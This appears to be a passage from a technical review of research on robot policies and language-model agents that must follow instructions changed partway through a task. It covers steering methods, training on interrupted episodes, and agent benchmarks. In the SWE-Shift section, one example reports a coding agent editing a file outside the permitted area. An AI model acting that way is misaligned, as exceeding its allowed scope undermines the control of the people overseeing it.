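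ReSteer slightly reduced single-task success, from 90% to 85% according to the paper's text, or to 87.5% if one averages the four tasks. Closing the oven fell from 100% to 80%, while putting the tea bag in the drawer rose from 60% to 70%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the generated switches, which they say are harder to learn from than ordinary demonstrations. The decline isn't inevitable, since single-task success on the LIBERO-Object tasks rose from 90.3% to 97.2%.

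### Training on interrupted episodes

The strongest evidence that switching data can fix the problem comes from Li and colleagues, who also ran the soup trials. They used two simulated tasks in which the robot should put one of two identical bowls on a plate. The tasks differ only in whether it should pick up the bowl on the stove or the one on a cabinet. The released π0.5 almost never followed the new instruction when the task was switched after step 12.

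To generate training data, they interrupted the policy and had a script move the arm to 15 cm above the other bowl. π0.5 then completed the new task from there. They kept 596 successful episodes, 477 of which included a switch, and trained π0.5 on them by plain imitation. They also trained a version in which the instruction can influence the robot's actions only through a pointer, an extra component that learns to locate the named object in the image.

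| Version of π0.5 (switches followed, %) | Switch at steps 12–42 | Switch after grasping the old bowl |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain imitation of switch episodes | 87.5 | 71.2 |
| With pointer | 89.4 | 70.0 |
| Plain imitation, revised episodes | 85.2 | 63.8 |
| With pointer, revised episodes | 92.1 | 76.7 |

With plain imitation, the same model learned to follow most switches from a few hundred interrupted episodes. This result matters most because it required no new architecture.

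Most remaining failures occurred when the robot switched from the cabinet bowl to the stove bowl. Li and colleagues replayed these failures and found that the robot had often straightened its elbow to the joint's limit while reaching for the cabinet, and then couldn't recover. This was an unexpected side effect of learning from the script, which stretched the arm high and far to get above the cabinet bowl. To fix it, they revised the episodes so that the script handed back control before the arm straightened too far. With the revised episodes, the pointer version improved by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but plain imitation got worse by 4.0.

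The recipe worked less well on π0. After training on episodes generated with π0, plain imitation followed 62.5% of switches at steps 12 to 42, and the pointer version followed 46.2%. Retraining π0.5 on its own successful switches didn't help here, although it gave ReSteer a modest further gain. Three ways of relabelling what the robot did after a switch didn't help either.

All these results come from a single pair of tasks in simulation, and the script read the bowls' exact positions from the simulator. The training also included no step for putting down the old bowl, so a robot that switches after grasping it lets go. The benchmark allows this, but a user would not accept it if the bowl were full.

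### The number of task pairs

With n tasks, there are n(n − 1) possible switches from one task to another. Ten tasks have 90, and 100 tasks have 9,900. Each switch can also happen at many different steps.

Collecting separate demonstrations for each switch would quickly become impractical. In *SwitchVLA*, Li and colleagues tried this for one switch, recording 200 interrupted demonstrations with a person controlling the robot. A standard policy trained on them passed 11 of 12 mid switches, compared with 12 of 12 for SwitchVLA, so real interruptions worked about as well as reversed recordings. The two-bowl experiment used about 240 switch episodes for each direction. At these rates, covering all 90 switches in LIBERO-Goal would take roughly 18,000 to 21,000 episodes, compared with about 500 ordinary demonstrations for its ten tasks.

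SwitchVLA avoids most of this growth. Its rollback actions depend only on the old task, and its advance actions only on the robot's current pose and the new task's starting pose. Adding a task therefore requires only ordinary demonstrations of that task.

ReSteer generates data for pairs of tasks, but it may not need every pair. Its switching data for LIBERO-Goal were 64% as large as the original dataset. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on only 20 of the 90 switches. (They call these five task pairs, which would give only 10 switches, so they probably mean all the switches among five tasks.) Success rose by 3.9% on the switches in the training data and by 3.7% on the others. The policy seems to have learned something general about following a new instruction, though the gains are only about a third of those from the full method. The switches left out of training took place in the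 same scene, so the result doesn't show whether the skill would transfer to a different kitchen.

### Rewarding the current instruction

Reinforcement learning could remove the need to construct switching examples, because the policy would learn from its own attempts. *Heed* proposes changing the instruction during training episodes and rewarding the robot only for what the user currently wants:

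r = r_task + 0.5 × r_obey.

The obedience term, r_obey, is 1 when the robot fulfils the current instruction. The task term, r_task, is 1 if the final instruction is fulfilled at the end of the episode. Completing the old task after a switch earns no reward. The planned training covers new goals, prohibitions ("do not ..."), two-step sequences and corrections such as "stop, put it back".

*Heed* has no results from this training yet, but its measurements of the starting policies suggest the training could be hard. After a switch at 40% or 70% of the usual task time, GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes, and π0.5 did so in 18. Since the robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, most attempts would give it nothing to learn from. Training could begin with earlier switches, which GR00T follows about a third of the time, and gradually move them later, but the current plan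 uses only the 40% and 70% points.

The reward also doesn't penalize a robot for finishing the old task before starting the new one. GR00T did this in 44 of its 96 successes, and each of those 44 would earn the full reward unless training reduced the reward for slower completion. A penalty for completing the cancelled task would discourage this directly.

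## Can a robot policy be made to respond without retraining?

When a robot is close to the object named in its old instruction, its policy may still produce slightly different actions under the old and new instructions, but the difference can be too small to change where the arm goes. *DeRail* introduces counterfactual action steering, which enlarges that difference while the robot is running and leaves the policy unchanged.

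After a switch, the software goes through four steps each time the policy predicts a new action chunk:

1. It measures how far the gripper is from the recorded path of every task except the new one. The distance to a task is the average distance to the 30 nearest gripper positions in that task's demonstrations.
2. It treats any task closer than a threshold, 10 cm in the simulations, as an interfering task. This is often the cancelled task, but it can be another one nearby.
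3. It runs the policy with the new instruction, then with the instruction for each interfering task, using the same camera images.
4. It pushes the actions for the new instruction further away from the actions for the interfering tasks.

The last step uses this formula:

a_final = a_new + Σ w_h (a_new − a_h), where w_h = 0.03 / d_h, up to a maximum of 0.6.

Here a_new is the action for the new instruction, a_h is the action for interfering task h, and d_h is the distance to that task in metres. With a 10 cm threshold, each weight is between 0.3 and 0.6. The formula doesn't apply to the gripper, which opens or closes as the policy predicts under the new instruction.

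Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the first number in each pair is movement toward the old object and the second is movement toward the new one. The policy outputs (0.5, 0.1) for the new instruction and (0.6, −0.1) for the old one. The gripper is 5 cm from the old task's path, so the weight is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. The steered action is

(0.5, 0.1) + 0.6 × (−0.1, 0.2) = (0.44, 0.22).

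The arm still moves partly toward the old object, but its direction has turned by about 15 degrees toward the new one. The software repeats the calculation at the next chunk, when the arm should be in a slightly better position. In successful LIBERO-Goal rollouts with π0.5, steering turned the arm's movement by about 10 degrees on average.

The method needs some difference to enlarge. If the policy outputs the same action for both instructions, the correction is zero.

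### How much steering helps

Steering raised the success rate of all five policies at every switching time in the main tests. The table shows success rates without steering, then with it.

| Policy (success, %) | LIBERO, step 10 | LIBERO, step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | CALVIN, steps 15–21 | CALVIN, steps 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 → 65.6 | 12.2 → 15.6 | 11.3 → 25.4 | 5.4 → 13.8 | 0.0 → 4.6 |
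| π0 | 72.2 → 77.8 | 13.3 → 23.3 | 22.1 → 73.8 | 6.7 → 45.4 | 0.0 → 20.4 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 → 96.7 | 34.4 → 44.4 | 23.3 → 77.1 | 5.8 → 54.6 | 0.8 → 14.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 → 93.3 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 16.7 → 49.6 | 0.4 → 19.6 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 → 96.7 | 58.9 → 65.6 | 25.0 → 40.0 | 9.6 → 25.0 | 0.0 → 17.1 |

Steering produces its largest gain for π0.5 on CALVIN, raising success from 23.3% to 77.1% for switches in the earliest range. In the middle range, success rises from 5.8% to 54.6%. Steering helps much less at the latest switches. OpenVLA-OFT gains only three successes in 90 rollouts at step 25, which could be chance. In the last CALVIN range, every policy still fails at about four-fifths or more of switches.

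The gains also depend on the layout. With the CALVIN blocks scattered across the table, π0.5 still improved from 22.5% to 50.4% in the middle range, but LingBot-VA barely improved in the earliest range, from 33.7% to 34.5%.

In the physical trials with red and blue blocks, steering raised π0's successes out of 40 from 14 to 28 when the instruction changed at step 20, and from 8 to 24 when it changed at step 30. The researchers matched the block positions between steered and unsteered trials. Successes rose in all four combinations of direction and switching step, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each combination had 20 trials with steering and 20 without. π0 controlled the arm's joints rather than specifying gripper movements, so the method seems to work with either kind of action.

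Steering may help simply by making the robot move more forcefully. *DeRail* tested this possibility with π0 by changing the correction in several ways.

| Version (success, %) | LIBERO, step 20 | CALVIN, steps 15–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Full steering | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| Steered direction, original size of movement | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Original direction, movement doubled | 21.1 | 1.3 |
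| Correction reversed | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Steering away from a randomly chosen task | 25.6 | 22.9 |

Larger movements made the policy worse, while changing the arm's direction of movement without enlarging the movement kept nearly all of the benefit, so the direction of the correction matters most. Steering away from a random task helped on CALVIN but not on LIBERO, probably because CALVIN has only three tasks besides the target, so a random choice is often useful.

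The researchers also compared counterfactual steering with policy contrastive decoding, an earlier run-time method meant to make the policy depend more on the relevant object. It paints the objects named in the instruction out of a copy of the camera image, then favours actions that are more likely with the original image than with the altered one. In the middle CALVIN range, π0.5 succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with this method and 5.8% with neither method. Counterfactual steering did better than contrastive decoding in all 14 comparisons across π0 and π0.5, but the researchers kept the contrast strength from the earlier method's own experiments, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

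Steering is also faster than contrastive decoding. π0 took an average of 0.10 seconds per prediction on its own, 0.16 seconds with steering and 0.79 seconds with contrastive decoding. Steering takes 1.54 times as long as the unmodified policy, which adds a delay of about one control step at 20 steps a second. The delay is short because the software usually found few interfering tasks and ran the policy only 1.6 times per prediction on average. Running the instructions together as a batch could reduce it.

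### What steering requires

The full method requires a list of the tasks that might interfere, with an instruction and stored demonstrations for each. These are easy to provide for ten tasks in one fixed scene. In a home, the robot may face objects and requests that aren't on the list, and recorded paths may be misleading if the furniture has moved.

A simpler version avoids this requirement by steering away only from the instruction the user has just replaced. It uses a fixed weight and needs no demonstrations. With π0 in the middle CALVIN range, it succeeded in 35.4% of episodes, compared with 45.4% for the full method and 6.7% without steering. This version seems more practical for a robot with open-ended tasks, but *DeRail* tests it only with that one policy and range. The simpler version also can't correct for a third task that pulls the arm off course. Steering away from every other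 task at once is a poor substitute, with only 23.3% success even at its best weight.

Steering doesn't determine what the robot does with an object already in its gripper. If the robot is holding a bowl when the user asks for the wine bottle, the policy still has to predict when and where to let go of the bowl. Correcting the arm's movement could even carry the bowl away from a safe place to put it down.

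There is also no reason to expect the formula to make a robot stop. With one interfering task and a weight of 0.6, the steered action is zero only if the policy's action under "remain still" is exactly 0.375 times its action under the old instruction. A robot that needs to stop should instead have software that blocks its actions.

### Training on steered rollouts

Steering can also supply training data, so that the policy later switches to a new instruction without steering. On LIBERO-Goal, the researchers ran π0.5 with steering 450 times, changing the instruction at step 25 each time. They kept the successful rollouts, removed the part before the switch and labelled the rest with the new instruction. They then fine-tuned the original policy on 148 of these rollouts and 500 ordinary demonstrations. For comparison, they trained another policy on the same demonstrations and 148 successful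 rollouts collected without steering.

The researchers later repeated the process, starting from the retrained policy and collecting new steered rollouts with switches at step 40. They also adapted ReSteer, first using only its generated switches and then adding its self-refinement stage. None of the policies in this table used steering during evaluation.

| Version of π0.5 (LIBERO success, %) | Step 25 | Step 30 | Step 40 | Step 50 | Step 60 |
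|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 17.8 |
| Trained on unsteered successes | 48.9 | 32.2 | – | – | – |
| Trained on steered successes, one round | 52.2 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| Trained on steered successes, two rounds | – | – | 46.7 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| ReSteer, generated switches only | 38.9 | – | 26.7 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
| ReSteer, both stages | – | – | 31.1 | 32.2 | 30.0 |

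The policy improved on switches that came later than any in its training data. After the second round, its success rate at step 60 was more than double the original, although it still failed more than 60% of the time. One round of steered training did about as well as both stages of ReSteer, and two rounds did clearly better. This comparison may understate ReSteer, because its first stage had 148 generated switches for 500 demonstrations, a smaller proportion than in ReSteer's own experiments.

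Steered successes also seem to be better training examples than unsteered ones. In one pair of successful rollouts, the steered robot grasped the cream cheese immediately, while the unsteered robot missed on its first attempt. To test the effect on training, the researchers started steered and unsteered runs from the same saved states and kept 223 pairs in which both succeeded. The steered rollouts were 13% shorter on average. A policy trained on them succeeded in 41.9% of later tests, compared with 34.2% for one trained on the unsteered rollouts.

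On CALVIN, training π0.5 on steered rollouts gave only part of the benefit of steering. Training on rollouts from the earliest range raised its success there from 23.3% to 57.1%, and in the middle range from 5.8% to 23.8%. Steering the original policy gave 77.1% and 54.6%. On LIBERO at step 25, the retrained policy did better than the steered original, with 52.2% success compared with 44.4%.

Adding steering to a retrained policy may help little. When the researchers collected data for the second LIBERO round, the retrained policy with steering succeeded in 154 of 450 attempts (34.2%) at step 40. Without steering, it succeeded in 36.7% of attempts in the separate evaluation. The starting arrangements differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no sign of a large extra gain.

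Training from unusual starting positions need not harm performance on standard tasks. After two rounds of similar training, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.6% of standard LIBERO-Goal tasks, compared with 97.9% for the original release.

### Cutting old action chunks short

Other designs change the software around the policy. The simplest discard the rest of an action chunk when it becomes outdated. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses a separate model to detect when the camera images persistently differ from that model's predictions. It then cuts the chunk short and has the policy plan again. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) takes a similar approach. In one example, its checker detects that a robot has failed to grasp a bowl, discards the remaining actions and calls the policy for another attempt.

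These checks detect physical errors, so they might miss a change in the user's request. A robot reaching smoothly for the wrong object is still moving as its chunk predicts. The software would need a separate rule to discard the chunk whenever a new instruction arrives.

Some methods make a robot more responsive to its surroundings without replacing the current chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that adjusts each action using the latest observation. *SPINDLE* (2026) makes local corrections from the robot's sensed movement and is designed to keep both the existing chunk and the policy's usual schedule. After a change of instruction, these corrections could help the robot carry out the old task more accurately until the policy next runs.

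Real-time chunking, from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), creates a different problem. The robot continues with its current chunk while the policy computes the next one in the background, so it never has to pause. To join the two smoothly, the method makes the new chunk partly agree with the old one. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) divides a chunk of H actions into three parts:

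H = d + r + s.

The first d actions cover the computing delay and follow the old chunk fully. The old chunk has less and less influence on the next r actions and none on the last s.

This agreement is useful because, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains, two successive chunks can each be sensible but continue in different ways, and jumping between them can cause jerky or unfamiliar motion. But if the user has just cancelled the old task, the same agreement carries part of that task into the new chunk. An engineer could turn off the pull over the r actions when the instruction changes, but the robot would then change its motion more abruptly. Removing the first d actions as well would require the robot to pause or slow down while the policy computes.

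If the policy doesn't respond to new instructions, cutting an action chunk short only gets the new instruction to it sooner. The tests in *DeRail* already discard leftover actions, and most late switches still fail. Saving a fraction of a second can still matter early in a movement, when the policy's ability to switch is declining fastest.

### Giving the policy different commands

Hierarchical systems such as Hi Robot use a language model to turn the user's request into short commands for a lower-level policy. This helps when the policy can't understand a remark like "that's not trash" but can follow "put down the bowl". It doesn't help if the policy has stopped responding to any new command from its current position.

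Accounts differ on how quickly Hi Robot can respond. Liu and colleagues, who built VITA-E, say it changes course only after finishing the current short step, whereas Shi and colleagues have its upper model run again as soon as the user speaks.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much rewording an instruction can achieve. Its system, RoboHarness-Zero, uses a vision-language model to supervise a robot policy without retraining it. The policy starts with the user's full instruction, and the supervisor normally checks progress every 160 control steps, or eight seconds. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewrites the instruction. After two physical failures on the same step of the task, the supervisor can briefly move the robot directly.

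With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 141 of 200 simulated kitchen scenes, compared with 115 on its own. The supervised policy completed 37 scenes that it had failed alone, but failed 11 that it had completed alone. In 12 of the 37 scenes, the supervisor changed only the wording of the instruction. The policy also completed three of those 12 when software repeated the original instruction at regular intervals, so the new wording wasn't necessarily responsible for all 12 successes.

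Rewording seems less useful once a policy is committed to the wrong object. In one scene, the robot had to pick up a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board, but it reached for a knife. The supervisor told it to "place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board", but the policy still delivered the knife. The supervisor then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task. Of the policy's original failures, the full system rescued 6 of the 20 that involved a wrong target and 5 of the 9 that involved the wrong order or a missed step.

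The user's request never changed in these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about switching. Close supervision can also be slow. The supervisor queried its language model an average of 71 times per episode, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the running time.

### Moving the arm without the policy

If a policy ignores commands because of where the arm is, another part of the system can move the arm first. Shen and colleagues do this with short programs that position the robot's base and gripper, then return control to the policy. Fifteen of their 37 rescues and 9 of their 11 lost successes involved such a takeover. Takeovers usually came after harder failures, so these numbers don't show whether they helped or hurt overall. Moving the arm also doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow the instruction. In five cases after a first intervention, the policy couldn't find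 or select the correct target once it regained control.

Tripwire, from Chen and colleagues, offers a similar option. After its program halts the robot, the supervising agent can wait, move the robot directly, or restart the policy with a different instruction. The agent can also write a new program for the new situation.

This last ability mattered in simulation. Without tripwires, the same agent regained control only between policy calls, and the robot avoided touching people in 61.3% of episodes. The rate rose to 81.3% with tripwires that the agent could rewrite, but it was again 61.3% when the agent had to keep its first tripwire.

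These programs don't respond to speech, so designers would have to add new instructions as a trigger. If the policy then ignored the new instruction, the agent could still stop the policy and move the arm elsewhere. The published physical trials didn't test this, because the agent always returned to the original task after an interruption.

VITA-E takes the most direct approach by returning the arm to its initial pose before starting the new task. It runs two copies of the same model, an active one that acts and a standby one that listens. Each response begins with a marker that sets whether the software speaks, acts or halts. When the user asks for another task, the standby copy stops the active one, and the software reverses the arm's stored movements, starting with the latest. The standby copy then becomes active and starts the new task.

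This design could work even with a policy that can't switch partway through a task, because the policy only has to follow the new instruction from a familiar starting pose. It may be one reason VITA-E switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials. However, Liu and colleagues did not test a version that skipped the return, so the trials don't show how much the return contributed. Running two models also requires more computing power.

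Returning to the start takes time and can undo useful work. If a user redirects a bowl from the shelf to the sink while the robot is carrying it, VITA-E would first retrace its path. A policy that could switch directly would only need to change the bowl's destination. Reversing the arm's movements has the same limits in VITA-E as in SwitchVLA. Liu and colleagues plan to look for smoother transitions between tasks.

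## How well do language-model agents adapt when the user changes the request?

A software agent receives a revised instruction as ordinary text and, unlike a robot, has no arm to reposition. It can still carry on with the old request, or change its answer without changing the web page or files it depends on. The most direct test is InterruptBench, from Zou and colleagues, in which agents receive a new message partway through a task on a website.

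### Updates to web tasks

Zou and colleagues started with the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three altered requests, each with a follow-up message that restores the original meaning through an addition, a revision (a correction) or a retraction. The existing answer checks therefore still work.

The agent first works through the altered request without interruption, and the software counts its actions. The software then replays the first 60% of those actions, adds the follow-up message and lets the agent continue. The message arrives between actions, so the test doesn't cover updates that arrive while the model is reasoning.

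The main measure is the share of tasks completed within k actions of the update:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k].

Here N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes between the update and completing task i. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions of the update and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40% and 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 33% and 38%. The three open-weight models did worse. Within 30 actions, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 30%, Qwen3 26% and Mistral Large 3 23%. (Zou and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-480B in their setup but Qwen3-235B in every results table, so it's unclear which they ran.) Completion rates level off after about 10 actions, so more time would probably have helped little.

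The table compares these agents' results with and without the update, checked against the final request in both cases. The percentages come from the paper's outcome counts, which give Mistral a slightly lower figure than its curve does.

| Model (success without → with update, %) | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 → 55.2 | 2.4 → 53.9 | 30.3 → 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 → 44.2 | 4.2 → 41.2 | 26.1 → 38.8 |
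| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 → 38.2 | 4.8 → 37.0 | 17.6 → 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5 → 29.7 | 1.8 → 26.1 | 16.4 → 29.7 |
| Qwen3 | 8.5 → 26.7 | 0.6 → 26.1 | 20.0 → 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5 → 21.8 | 2.4 → 17.6 | 12.7 → 19.4 |

(The appendix captions for revisions and retractions swap the labels of two outcomes. The main text's labels fit the curves, so the table uses those.)

Revisions give the clearest evidence that agents use the new message, because almost no run succeeds without it. Retractions give the weakest evidence, because the message wasn't always necessary. Opus completed 30.3% of the retraction tasks without learning that it could drop a requirement, even though Zou and colleagues had reviewed each task to make sure the message was needed.

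Success after an update hardly depends on the kind of update. Opus's success rate is between 51.5% and 55.2% for all three kinds. The agents may be unable to do the tasks they fail even without an interruption. Runs that gave them the full request from the start would settle this, but the benchmark has none.

In one published case, an agent failed to adapt because it didn't update the web page it was using. It was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

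### What an update costs

In the addition tests, updates barely changed the average number of actions, which ranged from one fewer to 0.8 more. They had a larger effect on how much the models wrote. The next table shows the change in output tokens (the word fragments a model generates) compared with the run without an update.

| Model (change in tokens, additions) | All tasks | Succeeded only with update | Succeeded both times | Failed both times |
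|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +138 | −93 | +159 | +351 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +671 | −124 | −897 | +1,128 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1,699 | +331 | −188 | +2,624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +186 | −239 | −78 | +304 |
| Qwen3 | +38 | +103 | −218 | +51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +89 | +165 | +6 | +36 |

For the Claude models and DeepSeek, most of the extra effort went into tasks they failed anyway. When an agent succeeded both times, it usually needed about the same effort or less, which suggests that it built on its earlier work instead of starting again.

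For each model, an update caused failure in only one to five tasks that the agent had otherwise completed. In Sonnet's four cases, the agent also took about 22 more actions and wrote 8,584 more tokens on average.

Retractions reduced the average number of actions for every model, by 1.7 to 8.1. Without the retraction, an agent may keep looking for something that meets a requirement the user no longer has.

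### Several updates and different timings

Zou and colleagues also wrote requests that needed three updates of mixed kinds.

| Model (success, %) | No updates | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
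| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |

The agent lacks something it needs until the third update, so it should usually fail before then. The rising rates therefore don't mean that agents work better when users interrupt them more often. It is fairer to compare the last column with the single-update results, because the agent has the whole request in both. Opus drops from over 50% to 41.8%, while Sonnet and Haiku do about as well in both tests. This comparison is only rough, because the two tests use different requests.

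DeepSeek's score fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third update, a difference of one task out of 165. Zou and colleagues suggest that new information interfered with old, but a one-task difference is weak evidence for that.

Another test introduced the update after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original run. Opus did better with later updates, rising from 47.3% at the 20% point to 57.0% at the 80% point, while Sonnet fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. Robot policies do much worse with later changes, but these web updates never made finished work useless, so an agent interrupted late might already have the right page open.

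Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models perform worse with late updates, but the evidence is unreliable. The published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at the last three positions, as are those for Qwen3 and Mistral at the 80% position. These are presumably copying errors.

### Moving on to another goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents for a bank, an airline and a shop. A simulated customer raises a list of goals one at a time, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a charge. The benchmark has 315 tasks and five customer personalities, from patient to suspicious. Its reported total of 2,835 task sequences probably counts each task three times for each of three models.

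The benchmark has four metrics:

- **Task success** is a weighted score, with 45% for correct actions, 30% for following the expected behaviour and 25% for giving the customer the right information.
- **Tool-use efficiency** gives 60% weight to the share of tool calls that run successfully and 40% to the share with valid inputs.
- **Redundancy** is the share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or go beyond two calls to the same function.
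- **Recovery time** counts the turns from a change of goal until the agent acknowledges it, makes a relevant tool call and achieves the new goal.

If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and the agent completes the three measured steps at turns 12, 13 and 15, its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. Rana and colleagues also report a recovery rate, the share of changes that the agent acknowledges without transferring the customer to a human, whether or not it achieves the new goal.

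The results below are for the newly written airline and shop tasks and all the banking tasks.

| Domain and model (%) | Task success | Recovery rate | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 13.5 |
| Airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 24.1 |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | – | 17.6 |
| Shop, GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Shop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6 | 91.8 | 75.9 |
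| Shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 66.5 |
| Banking, GPT-4o | 51.3 | 79.3 | 61.5 |
| Banking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 58.5 | 71.8 |
| Banking, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 57.7 | 58.7 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which sometimes differ from its summary. For example, the summary gives Gemini a 48.6% recovery rate on airline tasks, but the detailed results give no figure because the researchers ran out of credits for the test.

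A high recovery rate can make an agent look more capable than it is. GPT-4o recovered from 88.0% of the goal changes in the shop, but its task success was only 50.7%, mainly because it often failed to give customers the required information. The redundancy figures may exaggerate waste, because an agent that looks up three different orders makes more than two calls to the same function.

The customers also don't usually change their minds. In one published conversation, the customer asks GPT-4o in the first message to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. GPT-4o unlocks the card, gets an error when it tries to file the dispute, and offers to transfer the customer to a human. It never has to abandon or undo anything. *AgentChangeBench* therefore mostly measures whether an agent can work through a list of requests. The models it tested are also now well over a year old.

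### When the user changes the code

A person working with a coding agent can also edit the files directly. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions in a collection of real coding conversations.

Their benchmark simulates such edits while an agent is fixing a software bug. Up to three times, when the agent reaches the relevant code, the benchmark changes a few lines and sends a message saying the user made the change. Each edit looks plausible but conflicts with the bug fix, and Tan and colleagues check that a known correct fix fails if the edit stays in place. An agent that always deferred to the latest change would therefore fail. The right response is to reconcile the code with the original task, which may mean overriding the user.

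The edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points across nine models and 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7, the third-best model without edits, fell from 76.5% to 62.7%. Qwen3-Coder-480B fell the most, from 57.2% to 40.7%.

The two strongest models were less stable on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%. With two runs per task, these drops amount to only five and four runs. Neither model's rate changed on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

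Tan and colleagues ran controls to find what caused the losses. Messages without code changes moved four models' success rates by −2.0 to +3.0 points. Code changes without messages lowered all four rates by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Small edits compatible with the task changed the average success rate across seven models by only 0.1 points. So the interruption itself did little harm, and agents mainly struggled with code changes that conflicted with the task.

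In 63.3% of the runs that failed because of the edits, the agent left the conflicting behaviour in place. In 13.9%, it replaced the user's code with something incorrect, and in 11.6% it resolved only part of the conflict. These rates varied by model. Opus 4.8 left the conflicting behaviour in place in only 17.2% of its failures but wrote an incorrect replacement in 37.9%.

### Results for newer models

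*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark saves an agent's work partway through a task, then continues from that point twice, once unchanged and once with a change to the task or its surroundings.

| System (success, %) | Without change | With change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 24.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 18.3 |
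| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4 | 12.1 |

These drops are much larger than those in *SWE-Touch*, but they cover 12 kinds of change. Only one is a revised goal, and the others include expired sessions, replaced processes and outdated test results. Huang and colleagues give no separate figure for revised goals in their main text. They describe two such cases in detail, both with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agent failed both tasks even when nothing changed.

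Among the kinds of change with published scores, a newly revealed requirement is the closest to a user changing the request. To score, an agent generally had to succeed both with and without the change. Thirteen of the 17 systems scored zero on this kind of change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 16.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 14.9%.

The scoring is also stricter after a change. In one case, a reviewer asked GPT-5.6 Sol to list one software package immediately after another. It did so and passed the original task checks, but it failed overall because it edited a file outside the permitted area and didn't recheck the current instructions after editing. In another case, the agent could have looked up a new requirement but finished without doing so. It might have done better if the user had sent the requirement as a message.

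Some other recent tests use similar terms for different problems. In the "goal shift" category of *TurnFlow*, the user moves from an undecided question to the details of carrying out a plan that no longer makes sense. The agent should notice this and question the latest request rather than simply follow it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that nine models were particularly weak in this category, with overall pass rates of 42.9% to 59.6% across all categories.

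### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on why agents fall back on old requests in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They turned 125 coding, maths, database, writing and tool-use problems into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for an answer. Most changes come before the agent has done any work, so the test isolates its ability to keep track of what the user currently wants.

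Eight models got 57.6% to 64.0% of the problems fully right when they received the final request directly, but 18.4% to 26.4% after the conversations with the most changes. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also reports substantial drops across model families when requests changed during a conversation.

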